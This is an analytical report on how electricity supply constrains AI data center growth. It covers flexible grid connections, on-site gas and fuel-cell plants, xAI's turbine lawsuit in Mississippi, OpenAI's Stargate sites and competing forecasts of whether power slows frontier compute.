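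Cryptocurrency miners have gone further. In Texas, miners had registered more than 750 MW of load that the grid operator, ERCOT, could control within preset limits. One company cut its demand by up to 95% at peak times, and in one month it earned more from this than from mining Bitcoin. Miners are a poor guide to what AI data centers can do, because miners can stop at any moment without losing work and earn much less from each unit of electricity.

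### Why companies hesitate

An idle AI data center loses far more in revenue than it saves on electricity. A 1 GW site with $8 billion in annual revenue earns about $900,000 an hour. Brancucci and colleagues estimate that it pays about $329 million a year for energy, or less than $40,000 an hour, so a discount on power would persuade few operators to stop. Earlier connection is worth far more. For a 500 MW site, the researchers estimate that starting three years sooner adds $2.3 billion to $3.2 billion in earnings and $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion in costs. The added earnings cover the extra costs if the site starts at least two years sooner. A company that could get firm power elsewhere within that time would have little reason to accept cuts.

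Many operators have also promised their own customers uninterrupted service and pay penalties if they fail. A colocation company would have to get several tenants to agree on who cuts back and how to share the savings. Partly for these reasons, data centers have rarely joined programs that pay customers to cut demand.

Utilities also have doubts, because a planner who decides not to build a power line must be sure that the site will cut its demand on the worst day. An operator that ignores an order for an hour keeps about $900,000 in revenue per gigawatt, so the penalty must exceed that amount or the utility must be able to disconnect the site itself. In a paper described by the University of Chicago, Dunlap supports binding commitments because they shift the risk of shortages from ordinary customers to data center operators.

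The contracts are also hard to write. Johnson and colleagues argue that a limit on annual energy is not enough, and that agreements should specify how deep, frequent and long the cuts can be. Two California programs for interruptible customers cap cuts at 180 hours a year or 10 events a month. A cap protects the customer, but in an unusually bad year a site could use up its hours while the grid was still short of power.

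Cuts can also become more frequent after a company signs. Brancucci and colleagues assume in their main results that each site is the only flexible one in the area. If a second site joins the same constrained line, the utility has to decide whether to cut both in proportion or cut the newer one first. Proportional cuts could interrupt the first site for more hours than its developer planned. Cutting the newer site first would protect the first, but each later developer would get a worse offer.

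## Can data centers generate their own power instead?

A data center with its own power plant can start operating before it gets a grid connection, or run without one. xAI first did this at large scale in Memphis in 2024, and by October 2026 US developers had announced more than 100 gas plants for data centers. These plants cost billions of dollars per gigawatt and pollute the air nearby, and permit and pipeline problems have delayed some.

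### Four ways to connect

The meter sits where a site's wires join the utility's, and a power plant on the customer's side is "behind the meter". The industry uses that phrase for very different arrangements. Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters*, a SemiAnalysis report, separate four:

- **Grid-supplied.** The grid supplies the site, which has its own generators only for backup.
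- **Grid-parallel.** The grid and a local plant can both supply the site.
- **Export-only.** The local plant supplies the site and may sell its surplus, but the site has no right to import. The site is still electrically part of the grid.
- **Off-grid.** The site has no working connection.

The import limit matters most to a utility. Suppose four data centers each draw 1,000 MW:

| Arrangement | Local generation | Import limit | If all local generation fails |
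|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly grid | 250 MW | 1,000 MW | The grid carries the full load |
| Mostly local, large connection | 1,200 MW | 1,000 MW | The grid carries the full load |
| Mostly local, small connection | 1,200 MW | 250 MW | The site has to shed 750 MW |
| Off-grid | 1,200 MW | None | The site loses everything its batteries can't carry |

The second site might import almost nothing for years, but the utility still has to build for 1,000 MW, so the site could wait as long as an ordinary customer. The third site's request is for only 250 MW, which the substation in the earlier N-1 example could connect without a new line because it had room for 400 MW.

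Many companies plan to use on-site power until they get a grid connection, then keep the generators as backup or move them elsewhere. Meta's site in El Paso will run off-grid for five years and may then join the local utility's network. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta designed its Ohio campus never to connect. Latitude Media reports that BloombergNEF still expects most data centers to have a grid connection.

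### What companies are buying

Utilities favor gas turbines of about 400 MW, with a second turbine that runs on steam made with the exhaust heat. This combined cycle uses the least fuel per unit of electricity, but manufacturers have sold out of large turbines until after 2030. Data center companies mostly buy smaller machines. Efficiency in the table is the typical share of the fuel's energy that becomes electricity.

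| Equipment | Unit size | Speed | Efficiency | Local air pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle turbines | About 400 MW | 4 to 6 years in some regions | 55 to 60% | Low for the power produced |
| Aeroderivative turbines, adapted from jet engines | 30 to 115 MW | 13 months from order to completion at Abilene, Texas | 35 to 40% | Needs exhaust treatment |
| Gas engines | 0.5 to 20 MW | About 4 months at Memphis, with mobile units | 40 to 45% | Needs exhaust treatment |
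| Fuel cells | Small modules | Faster than large turbines | 50 to 60% | Very low |
| Solar with batteries | Any | Depends on land | No fuel | None |

Public prices are rare. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a report from the data firm Cleanview, describes the developer Crusoe's order for 29 turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power product. The price was $1.25 billion for 1.21 GW, or about $1,030 per kilowatt for the turbines alone.

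Engines have gained the most ground. Utilities rarely want them, so data centers face less competition for them, and more companies make them. Plants use them in very large numbers. Meta's El Paso plant will have 813 engines for 366 MW, and in December 2026 *ERock Will Supply Generators for 486-MW Texas Data Center Campus* (Proctor, 2026) reported another order for small units.

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They still emit carbon dioxide, but very little nitrogen oxide (NOx), a lung irritant that helps form smog. They respond slowly to sudden changes in load, so they need supercapacitors alongside them.

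Solar panels need neither an air permit nor a pipeline. The largest working example, in Sparks, Nevada, has 12 MW of panels and 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. A site that drew a constant 1 GW would need at least 4 GW of panels if they averaged a quarter of their rated output. Batteries to cover a 14-hour night would cost $2.8 billion at the $200 per kilowatt-hour assumed earlier, not counting extra capacity for cloudy weeks. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) attributes the small role of renewables on these sites to the land they need and their variable output. Patel's *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center* (2026) describes a planned Google complex in the Texas Panhandle that would combine more than 1 GW of wind, solar, storage and gas.

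### How much exists

SemiAnalysis counts 75 GW of binding equipment orders for on-site AI power, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. It expects only about 3 GW of IT power to run on on-site generation by the end of the year. SemiAnalysis sells this data, and outsiders can't easily check the order count.

Other organizations count projects instead of orders. Cleanview, which also sells data, uses permits and satellite images, and its latest figures are in Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Martos's *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (2026) gives the count by Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit, and Jaffe (2026) reports how much of that total is under construction. BloombergNEF's first count of 2026 is in Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026).

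| Count | Operating | Under construction | All plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, March 2026, worldwide | 2 GW | 7.5 GW | 114 GW |
| Cleanview, June 2026, US | 2.0 GW | 1.1 GW | 90 GW |
| Global Energy Monitor, mid-2026, US | Not included | 16.9 GW | 189 GW |
| Cleanview, autumn 2026, US | 4.9 GW | 15.8 GW | Over 115 GW |

Cleanview's 4.9 GW figure is fairly consistent with SemiAnalysis's forecast of 3 GW of IT power. At Epoch AI's usual ratios, that much IT power requires 3.6 to 4.2 GW of facility power, and on-site plants need spare generators on top of that.

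The construction figures are less reliable. Cleanview's figure grew fourteenfold in a few months, although Thomas (2026), in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, said in October that it had roughly quadrupled. Cleanview rebuilt its tracker in between, so some of the growth probably comes from a change in what it counts. In June, Thomas listed about 7.8 GW of projects where crews were building the data center, but work on the power plant hadn't visibly begun at most of those sites.

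Most of the announced capacity may never run. Human Progress quotes an estimate by Thomas that about 30% of proposed US gas plants have historically reached operation. At that rate, 57 GW of the announced 189 GW would reach operation. Binding orders are better evidence than announcements, but a project can still fail after placing one. Holbrook and colleagues describe a growing resale market for turbines, supplied partly by failed projects.

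### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

In June 2024 xAI began bringing mobile gas generators to its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, and the first chips had power by early September. It went on to use dozens of gas turbines, some without permits. The county later issued permits for turbines there, and the site now has a grid connection.

xAI's Colossus 2 data center is in Memphis, but the company placed its turbines across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, on a former Duke Energy site that an xAI affiliate bought in July 2025. xAI therefore needed an air permit from Mississippi, not from the Memphis authorities. Mississippi treated the trailer-mounted turbines as temporary and let them run for up to 12 months without a permit. In February 2026, *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) presented thermal images of turbines running there.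 In March, the state's permit board unanimously approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines.

The NAACP, a civil rights organization, and its Mississippi branch sued on April 14, 2026. They allege that xAI and a subsidiary built and ran 27 turbines without the required permits or the best available pollution controls (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). The alleged emissions are over 5,000 tons of NOx and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. A new plant of this type normally faces a full federal review if it could emit 250 tons of NOx a year.

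The suit relies on a part of the Clean Air Act that lets citizens enforce the law when regulators don't. In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, and Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19. Moltzen (2026) reports in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that the department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit. xAI asked an appeals court to pause the case, saying that the military relies on its Grok model for targeting.

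On October 30 Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her finding that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's air-quality plan. The finding undercuts the argument for running them without a permit, but she has not yet ruled on whether xAI broke the law. Other companies can't count on copying xAI's approach either. Federal rules exempt some portable engines that stay on a site for less than a year, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed in January 2026 that all except very small turbines must meet federal standards.

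xAI got its computing capacity about as fast as it hoped. Colossus 1 and 2 had 1,498 MW of gas turbines running by mid-2026, three-quarters of Cleanview's national total at the time.

### OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County

Stargate Frontier, in Shackelford County, Texas, is a more conventional project with a much larger plant. Vantage Data Centers is building the campus for OpenAI, with 1.4 GW of IT power. VoltaGrid, which sells power from its own generators, is installing the engines under a deal with Oracle, one of OpenAI's computing suppliers.

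VoltaGrid's first air permit covered 210 engines and 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needs. On November 19, 2026, Texas replaced it with one for 620 engines and 2,582 MW, according to *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026). Regulators had just resumed approving data center plants after a two-month pause. Satellite images show that construction was already well underway in October, before Texas issued the larger permit. Holbrook and colleagues wrote in September that operations were about to start, though Thomas expected most of the power in 2027.

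The plant can generate much more power than the campus needs. At Epoch AI's highest ratio for facility power, the campus would draw 1.96 GW, which takes 471 of the 620 engines. The other 149 cover breakdowns and maintenance. If each engine were out of service 5% of the time, 31 would be down on an average day. Losing one engine cuts the plant's output by less than 0.2%, while a plant with five 400 MW turbines would lose 20% with one out of service.

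Maintaining this many engines takes constant work. Caterpillar schedules an overhaul of its own engines every 20,000 hours, or about every two and a half years. If VoltaGrid's engines need the same, crews at Frontier would overhaul about five a week.

### What a year is worth

Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of a power plant for an off-grid site with 1 GW of IT power at about $5 billion. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much sooner the site opens and on what the company earns in the meantime:

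break-even head start = cost of the plant ÷ (yearly revenue × share left after other costs)

They estimate that a gigawatt can earn $100 billion a year from selling access to AI models, with a gross margin above 90%, so the plant would pay for itself in about 20 days. Thomas uses $10 billion to $12 billion a year, which is rent for the computers. That range matches a contract in which Microsoft will pay the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW, or $11.6 billion per gigawatt per year.

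The share of revenue left after other costs depends mainly on whether the company has already bought its chips. If it has, and has nowhere to plug them in, nearly all the revenue from an earlier start is a gain. If it would otherwise buy them later, the earlier revenue also has to pay for them. In this table, the 90% in the second row and both 20% shares are assumptions, and $8 billion is the middle estimate from Brancucci and colleagues' study of flexible data centers.

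| Yearly revenue per GW | Share left | Break-even head start |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 90% | 20 days |
| $11.6 billion, chips already bought | 90% | 6 months |
| $11.6 billion, chips not yet bought | 20% | 26 months |
| $8 billion, chips not yet bought | 20% | 38 months |

If generating its own power lets a data center open exactly one year earlier, the plant breaks even when a gigawatt earns $5 billion a year after other costs. That is 5% of SemiAnalysis's revenue figure but 43% of the rental figure. OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore sensibly pay for a plant that a landlord renting out chips at an ordinary profit could not justify.

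The $100 billion figure is probably too high for planning. It is based on every added gigawatt selling at today's prices, which may fall as companies build more. Even a tenth of that amount, at the same margin, would repay the plant in under seven months.

The $5 billion may also overstate the extra cost. Large grid customers increasingly have to finance new generation too, and the owner of an on-site plant can later sell it or keep it as backup. If the owner recovered half the cost, every break-even time in the table would halve.

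Fuel for on-site generation costs about as much as grid energy. Energy Transfer has contracted to deliver 150 million cubic feet of gas a day to a Texas campus, enough for about 750 MW of engines. At that rate of fuel use, and assuming a gas price of $4 per million British thermal units, the fuel for 1 GW of constant power costs about $300 million a year. Brancucci and colleagues estimate $329 million for grid energy.

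The calculation is most sensitive to delay. If a grid connection would take five years and an on-site plant takes two, the three-year head start pays off in the first three rows. If the plant is a year late, the shorter head start pays off in only the first two.

### What goes wrong

A developer can request a grid connection with a few million dollars, but an off-grid plant needs deposits on equipment long before it earns anything. Lenders want a signed customer before they lend, the customer wants a believable opening date before signing, and the developer can't offer that date without having paid the deposits. Companies such as VoltaGrid help by owning the plant and selling its output under long contracts. Some tenants sign separate contracts for the building and the power, and may end up paying for one while the other is late.

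**Air permits.** Regulators consider how much a plant would emit if it ran at full power all year. At 250 tons of any one pollutant, most simple gas plants face a full federal review, with modeling and public comment. In an example from Holbrook and colleagues, well-controlled engines that emit 0.1 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour would reach 250 tons at about 259 MW. In the Dallas and Houston areas, where ozone levels exceed federal limits, the threshold is 25 tons, or about 26 MW of the same engines. Combined-cycle plants, the most efficient type of gas plant, generally face a threshold of 100 tons instead of 250.

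The developer of Project Jupiter, an Oracle and OpenAI campus in New Mexico, tried to keep its power plants under the threshold. In November 2025 it applied for permits for two separate turbine plants. One could have emitted 521 tons of NOx a year, but the developer offered to limit its operation to stay at 248.9. State regulators said they couldn't enforce a limit so close to the threshold. The developer lowered the limit to 245, and the applications drew about 7,155 public comments. In April 2026 it withdrew both applications and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons of NOx, 92% less than the turbines. The state's Supreme Court halted the permit process in August and refused in September to let it resume.

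Nebius made the same switch at its New Jersey site after trouble with an air permit put at risk seven of the nine batches of computing it owed Microsoft. Regulators can approve fuel cells very quickly. Texas approved a proposed 560 MW plant in under four weeks for a $900 fee, though a permit that cheap is weak evidence that anyone will build the plant.

**Pipelines.** Jupiter's gas pipeline was due in August 2026, but the company building it did not yet have an approved route, and the date is now February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May, and not enough for the whole 2.45 GW until mid-2028. Pipelines are easier to build in Texas because one that stays inside the state needs no federal approval of its route, though a developer building a private line can't force landowners to sell. The amount of gas under contract is a useful check on a project's claims. The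 Texas campus that has applied for an air permit for 5,230 MW has contracted gas for only 750 MW.

**Labor.** Large steam plants need boilermakers, and the United States has only about 10,200. Engines don't need boilermakers, but they do need electricians, and the adjacent data center is trying to hire them too.

Off-grid generators have to handle the power swings of AI training without help from the grid. At Colossus 1, the load jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, and xAI added 150 MW of batteries. Many modern turbines also keep their emissions low only above about half of full power, so a large enough drop in training load can increase pollution as well as strain the turbines.

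A site that depends on batteries, solar panels or fuel cells may fail to detect its own short circuits. Breakers detect a short circuit by the surge of current it causes. Engines and turbines can supply five to ten times their normal current, but the electronics behind batteries, solar panels and fuel cells allow only 1.2 to 2 times. Such a site can add synchronous condensers, which are spinning machines that supply the missing current. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that with fuel cells, Jupiter would also need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, while the largest existing installation has 58 MW.

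AI companies have become more tolerant of interruptions, which makes on-site power easier to accept. Some of Meta's AI data centers are designed for 99% availability. SemiAnalysis puts the average availability of the US grid at 99.93%, or about 6 hours of outages a year, while reported availability at the Nevada solar site was 99.2%, or about 70 hours of outages. At $11.6 billion a year, the 64-hour difference costs a 1 GW site about $85 million, far less than a year's delay, though a sudden outage can also destroy a training run's recent progress.

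### Neighbors, emissions and bills

People who live near these plants object mainly to air pollution and noise. Gas plants emit NOx and fine particles, which Gulf News' *AI data centers drive off-grid gas boom, rivaling Mexico’s power capacity* links to lung and heart disease. Southaven residents have filed a proposed class action over noise from xAI's plant, which they say lowers their home values.

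In Texas, many neighbors have no chance to object before a data center's power plant starts. Simon (2026) reports in *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* that regulators have let data centers start up thousands of pollution sources under a standard permit that requires no public notice or environmental review. Data centers in the state had permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas by late November. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa promised during the campaign to pause data center permits, but says she can't stop projects that already have them.

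Climate groups object to the plants' carbon dioxide emissions. BloombergNEF estimates that if developers build every announced US plant, the plants will emit 345 million tons of greenhouse gases a year by 2035, 152 million more than if the same sites used the grid. Actual emissions will be lower because developers won't build every plant. Few of the plants would use the efficient combined-cycle design. BloombergNEF also warns that owners may keep running a "temporary" plant after the grid arrives, since they have already paid for it.

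Amazon's plans in Pecos County, Texas, include one of the largest of these plants, with 7.65 GW of capacity and a permit to emit 33 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. A spokesperson quoted in *Scoop* (Thomas, 2026) responded that Amazon believes in "paying the full costs of powering our operations", that the plant won't raise Texas families' electricity costs, and that the site can move to the grid when a connection is ready. The statement doesn't address the complaint about pollution. Matthias Fripp of the think tank Energy Innovation disputes the part about bills, because more demand for gas could raise prices for the roughly 60% of American households that heat or cook with it.

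## How much does electricity slow the growth of frontier compute?

The largest AI data centers have kept growing at a nearly steady rate, even though grid connections can take years. The first sign of a slowdown is in the sites companies plan to finish in 2028, and electricity is only one possible cause.

### Power and compute at the largest site

Since August 2024 the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every 7 months, according to Epoch AI. The record for IT power has doubled about every 10 months. Something that doubles every *m* months grows each year by a factor of

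2^(12/m)

which is 3.3 for compute and 2.3 for power.

A site's compute is its power multiplied by its compute per watt. Compute per watt must therefore have grown by a factor of 3.3 ÷ 2.3 = 1.43 a year, or 43%. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a similar figure, roughly 40% a year, for gains in the energy efficiency of AI hardware. On a logarithmic scale, more power accounts for about 70% of the growth in compute and better chips for 30%.

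xAI's two Memphis sites fit this pattern. In February 2025 Colossus 1 had the equivalent of 200,000 H100 chips on 278 MW of IT power, or about 720 per megawatt. Colossus 2 had about 1,200 per megawatt in late November 2026, a gain of about a third a year.

The close match is partly luck, because there are few records. The power trend rests on six, and in two of those Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, broke its own earlier record. When Epoch AI simulated errors in its estimates, growth ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 times a year for power and from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year for compute.

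Extending both trends to late November 2026 gives about 1.4 GW of IT power and 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has 1,246 MW, about 10% below trend, and nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents, slightly above trend. So electricity has not pushed the record off its trend. But it may have held the trend itself down, since companies were already struggling to get power when the trend began.

### What a slowdown would cost

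Epoch AI expects five more power records by May 2028. The two due by early 2027 roughly follow the trend, but the three due in 2028 would have only about half the power needed to stay on it. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, would have 2,263 MW, compared with about 4,600 MW on the trend. If the fitted curve is allowed to bend, it grows by only 1.5 times a year after the bend.

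Epoch AI calls this weak evidence of a slowdown. The list of record-setters may also be incomplete, because a company that breaks ground in late 2026 could still finish a gigawatt site in 2028. Better chips would make up some of the shortfall. Epoch AI estimated in June that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. That is about 70% of the compute the trend predicts, on about half the power.

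The table below illustrates a slowdown and is not a forecast. It starts from Colossus 2 and assumes that efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, so if power grows 1.5 times in a year, compute grows 2.1 times.

| Years after late 2026 | Power on trend | Compute on trend (H100-equivalents) | Power, slower | Compute, slower (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 GW | 1.5 million | 1.25 GW | 1.5 million |
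| 1 | 2.9 GW | 5 million | 1.9 GW | 3.2 million |
| 2 | 6.6 GW | 16 million | 2.8 GW | 6.6 million |
| 3 | 15 GW | 54 million | 4.2 GW | 14 million |

After three years, the slower site has about a quarter of the compute it would have had on trend, which puts it a little over a year behind. The lag grows over time, and the site would need another 1.8 years to reach 54 million.

The trend would be hard to sustain even with unlimited power, so electricity doesn't explain the whole gap. A 15 GW site would draw more power than New York City does at its summer peak of about 11 GW. Epoch AI estimates that the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, cost $31.2 billion for 824 MW of IT power, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the 15 GW site would cost nearly $580 billion. By comparison, Amazon's capital spending for all of 2026 is heading toward $220 billion, according to Data Center World's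 *Data Center Digest*. The 4.2 GW site would cost about $160 billion, which the biggest companies could plausibly finance.

The largest AI data center accounted for only 2 to 3% of the world's AI data center capacity at the end of 2025, which was about 30 GW. A company that can't get 5 GW in one place can build five 1 GW sites, which serve its users just as well. Whether those sites can also train one model together depends on the network links between them.

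### Planned dates and actual ones

Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt data centers in two years or less. It measures from when satellite images or permits show land clearing to when the site reaches 1 GW of facility power. This excludes any time the developer spent waiting for a utility before clearing the land, so a site that waited five years for a connection and then took two to build would count as a two-year project.

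The Abilene and New Carlisle campuses started at about the same time. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* dates the first vertical construction at Abilene to September 2024. Abilene's developer, Crusoe, relied heavily on on-site gas and opened two buildings in 12 months. The next two were due in March 2026 and weren't running in June. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which runs on grid power, passed 1 GW in March 2026. It reached 1 GW before Abilene did, without building a power plant, but Amazon had a utility that could supply it, and many developers don't.

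Abilene is one of seven US sites in Stargate, the data center program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) describes where they stood in April:

| Site | Planned facility power | Expected completion | Main source of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Late 2026 | On-site gas and grid |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2 GW | Late 2028 | On-site gas |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Late 2028 | On-site gas |
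| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Late 2028 | Mostly new plants and storage funded by the developer |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Late 2028 | 70% solar, wind and batteries |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Late 2028 | Local utility, with batteries |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Unknown | Probably grid |

Only 0.3 GW of more than 9 GW was running. Five sites shared the same completion date, which suggests that the dates were rough.

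Epoch AI first credited Abilene with 0.6 GW, then halved the figure after an Oracle post implied that only 200 MW of IT power was in use. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, it also moved the opening of the last two buildings from July to November. The current figure of 824 MW assumes that they opened on November 1. Oracle gave no date for them in September, so Epoch AI estimated one from satellite images, in which Building 8 looked about as complete in March as Building 3 had seven months before it opened.

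OpenAI also gave up a plan to expand Abilene to about 2 GW, but power wasn't the reason. Sightline Climate (2026), which sells data on energy projects, blames disputes over financing and OpenAI's changing forecasts of its own needs. The developer soon found another customer in Microsoft, which took the adjacent 900 MW.

Estimates for a single project can differ widely, as they do for Project Jupiter in New Mexico. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027. The same month, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) moved their estimate for first power to 2029 in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, because the state had refused a right-of-way for the gas pipeline and federal regulators had opened a full review. By September, their firm, SemiAnalysis, expected the first gas in spring 2027.

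### Are half of 2026's projects late?

Early in 2026, Sightline Climate (2026) estimated that 30 to 50% of the data center capacity due worldwide that year was unlikely to open by December. It counted at least 16 GW in about 140 projects, of which only 5 GW was under construction (Latitude Media, 2026). The other 11 GW showed no sign of construction, which usually takes 12 to 18 months (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026).

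Taken literally, those numbers would mean 69% of the capacity would be late, more than Sightline predicted. Sightline probably allowed for construction it had not detected. Even if half the capacity were late, 8 GW would open in 2026, about 40% more than in 2025.

Sightline's estimate was global and concerned opening dates, but TechSpot (2026) applied it to American AI data centers and wrote that they would be "delayed or canceled".

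Knuhtsen and colleagues reject the estimate. In a US version of the figures, Sightline expected 12 GW and found 5 GW under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues conclude from satellite images that the two largest cloud companies alone are building more than 5 GW. They think Sightline's list leans toward large, publicly announced projects by newcomers, which are the most likely to be delayed. One such project, a 5 GW campus called Data City, was supposed to open its first 300 MW in 2026, but the images show no work on the land.

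Independent reporting supports the claim that Sightline's count is too low. Latitude Media reports that Amazon's cloud business added 3.8 GW in 12 months and Microsoft added 2 GW. Their combined 5.8 GW is about as much as Sightline's figures imply for the whole world in 2025, though the companies' totals may include smaller sites that Sightline leaves out.

SemiAnalysis also points out that its forecast of what the largest cloud companies will build for themselves by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% in six months. That is weaker evidence, since a stable forecast can still be wrong and SemiAnalysis sells this one. But its approach is more useful for frontier compute, because a few rich companies own most of the largest training sites, and they don't lose chips when a speculative campus elsewhere fails.

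As for causes, Sightline lists power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition. The three delays that Knuhtsen and colleagues examine most closely did not come from a grid queue:

- Nebius's New Jersey site was to have 100 MW by the end of 2025 and had about 25 MW in mid-December. Suppliers delivered late, and installing the cooling and electrical equipment took longer than the developer expected.
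- Core Scientific promised the cloud company CoreWeave 250 MW by the end of 2025, across several sites that included Denton, Texas. Denton fell behind, and Epoch AI puts it at 67 MW of IT power on that date. Permits, weather and a redesign for new Nvidia hardware all contributed.
- Project Jupiter lacked air permits and a pipeline.

Two of the three planned to generate their own power, so they are a poor sample of sites that depend on a utility. Ontiveros and colleagues, also at SemiAnalysis, describe the typical delay at utility-dependent sites, where a utility agrees to supply 500 MW by 2027, then says it can't until 2029 because transformers and circuit breakers won't arrive in time. The utility often pays no penalty.

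Figures on new data center proposals add little evidence about how much electricity slows compute growth, because they measure developers' interest more than what they will build. Munis (2026) reports that US developers added 25 GW to their plans in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the quarter before. But Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals above 100 MW worldwide in the first half of 2026, and says that new proposals remain at historic levels.

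### Three views of the power problem

A constraint binds if loosening it a little would let companies build more. Different constraints can bind different companies in the same year.

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, apparently from early 2025, takes the strongest position, calling electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Its main evidence is that developers choose sites by how soon they can get power, and care less about its price or the cost of land. xAI, for example, accepted gas generators that cost far more to run than a large power plant. CSIS also says the big cloud companies could not power all the chips they already had.

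CSIS traces the shortage to the kinds of plants the US has built. When the paper was written, total rated capacity had risen by 172 GW since 2010, but much of the growth was wind and solar, while coal plants closed. PJM accredits coal at 84% of its rated output, onshore wind at 34% and solar at 13%. When CSIS applied those percentages to the whole country, it found that accredited capacity had stayed flat or fallen. It concludes that a new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of accredited supply in the same region.

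That conclusion holds only for firm service. The Duke study of flexible loads found that existing plants could serve much more demand if customers accepted occasional cuts in supply. Works in Progress likewise argues that the country has enough electricity but has trouble delivering it to data centers.

Epoch AI argued the opposite in a December 2025 essay subtitled "Why power is less of a bottleneck than you think." According to the essay, power is a small part of the cost of an AI data center, so companies can afford expensive sources, and several of those sources can grow quickly.

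One gigawatt of IT power requires 1.2 to 1.4 GW from the grid, which costs about $400 million to $460 million a year at the energy price used earlier for flexible sites. Abilene's capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, spread over five years, is $7.6 billion a year, and the power bill is only about 5 or 6% of that. Building a $5 billion on-site plant would raise the capital cost by 13%.

Because electricity is a small share of the cost of compute, companies will pay almost any price for it. But they may not be able to get it sooner by paying more, since a transformer that takes three years to arrive still takes about three years if the buyer offers double. How far the small cost share keeps electricity from slowing compute growth depends on how quickly suppliers can expand.

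Ontiveros and colleagues take a middle position. They expect American data centers to add 21 GW of demand in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030, while the grid gains only about 15 GW of accredited capacity a year, rising to a little over 20 GW, some of which factories and other customers will need. They estimate that the national grid will run out of spare capacity by 2027, but they expect on-site generation to fill the gap and to power well over half of new US data centers from 2028. CSIS had worried that a gas plant ordered in 2025 would not run until 2030. Ontiveros and colleagues reply that getting around the turbine shortage "proved far easier than many had feared", because developers bought engines and fuel cells from other manufacturers.

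Colossus 2 supports the forecast of rapid growth in on-site power. Using its own turbines, the site went from 239 MW of IT power in October 2025 to 1,246 MW thirteen months later. But the forecast requires the whole industry to grow at that pace. It puts the market for on-site equipment above 50 GW a year by 2029, while only a few gigawatts are running today.

### What would settle the disagreement

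All three positions accept that new grid connections are slow, but they differ on how fast companies can find power in other ways. Data from the next two years should show which is closest. If on-site plants supply more than half of new capacity in 2028 and total additions stay near the forecast, SemiAnalysis is right. If on-site power stalls at a few gigawatts a year and total additions fall well short of the forecast, CSIS's view looks better. If additions keep pace through a mix of sources, including flexible grid service, and no single source dominates, Epoch AI's view would gain the most support.

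The number of chips in storage would be more direct evidence, since a company with chips it can't plug in is short of powered buildings. Empty, powered halls would instead indicate a shortage of chips, but few companies publish either number. Data Center World cites the property firm JLL's finding that only 1% of North American data center space was vacant in the first half of 2026, for the third year running. Empty halls are therefore rare, but that could reflect a shortage of either electricity or buildings.

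A fair test of on-site power would compare many pairs of sites like Abilene and New Carlisle, and would measure time from when the developer first looked for a site. Measuring from groundbreaking makes grid power look faster, because a developer usually breaks ground on a grid-connected site only after a utility has agreed to serve it.

### Chips, memory, money and labor

Even with unlimited electricity, the supply of chips would probably stop companies from growing much faster. If the 21 GW of new data centers that Ontiveros and colleagues expect in 2026 all went to AI, they would need about 19 million H100-equivalents, assuming 1.3 watts of facility power per watt of IT power and Colossus 2's 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. By Epoch AI's count, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide through the end of 2025. Much of the new space will hold ordinary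 servers, so the real need is smaller, but the limits set by electricity and chips look close to each other.

CSIS called access to chips a secondary concern for American companies. In China, chips are a bigger constraint than power. Huawei's site in Horinger has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 because it lacks chips, not power.

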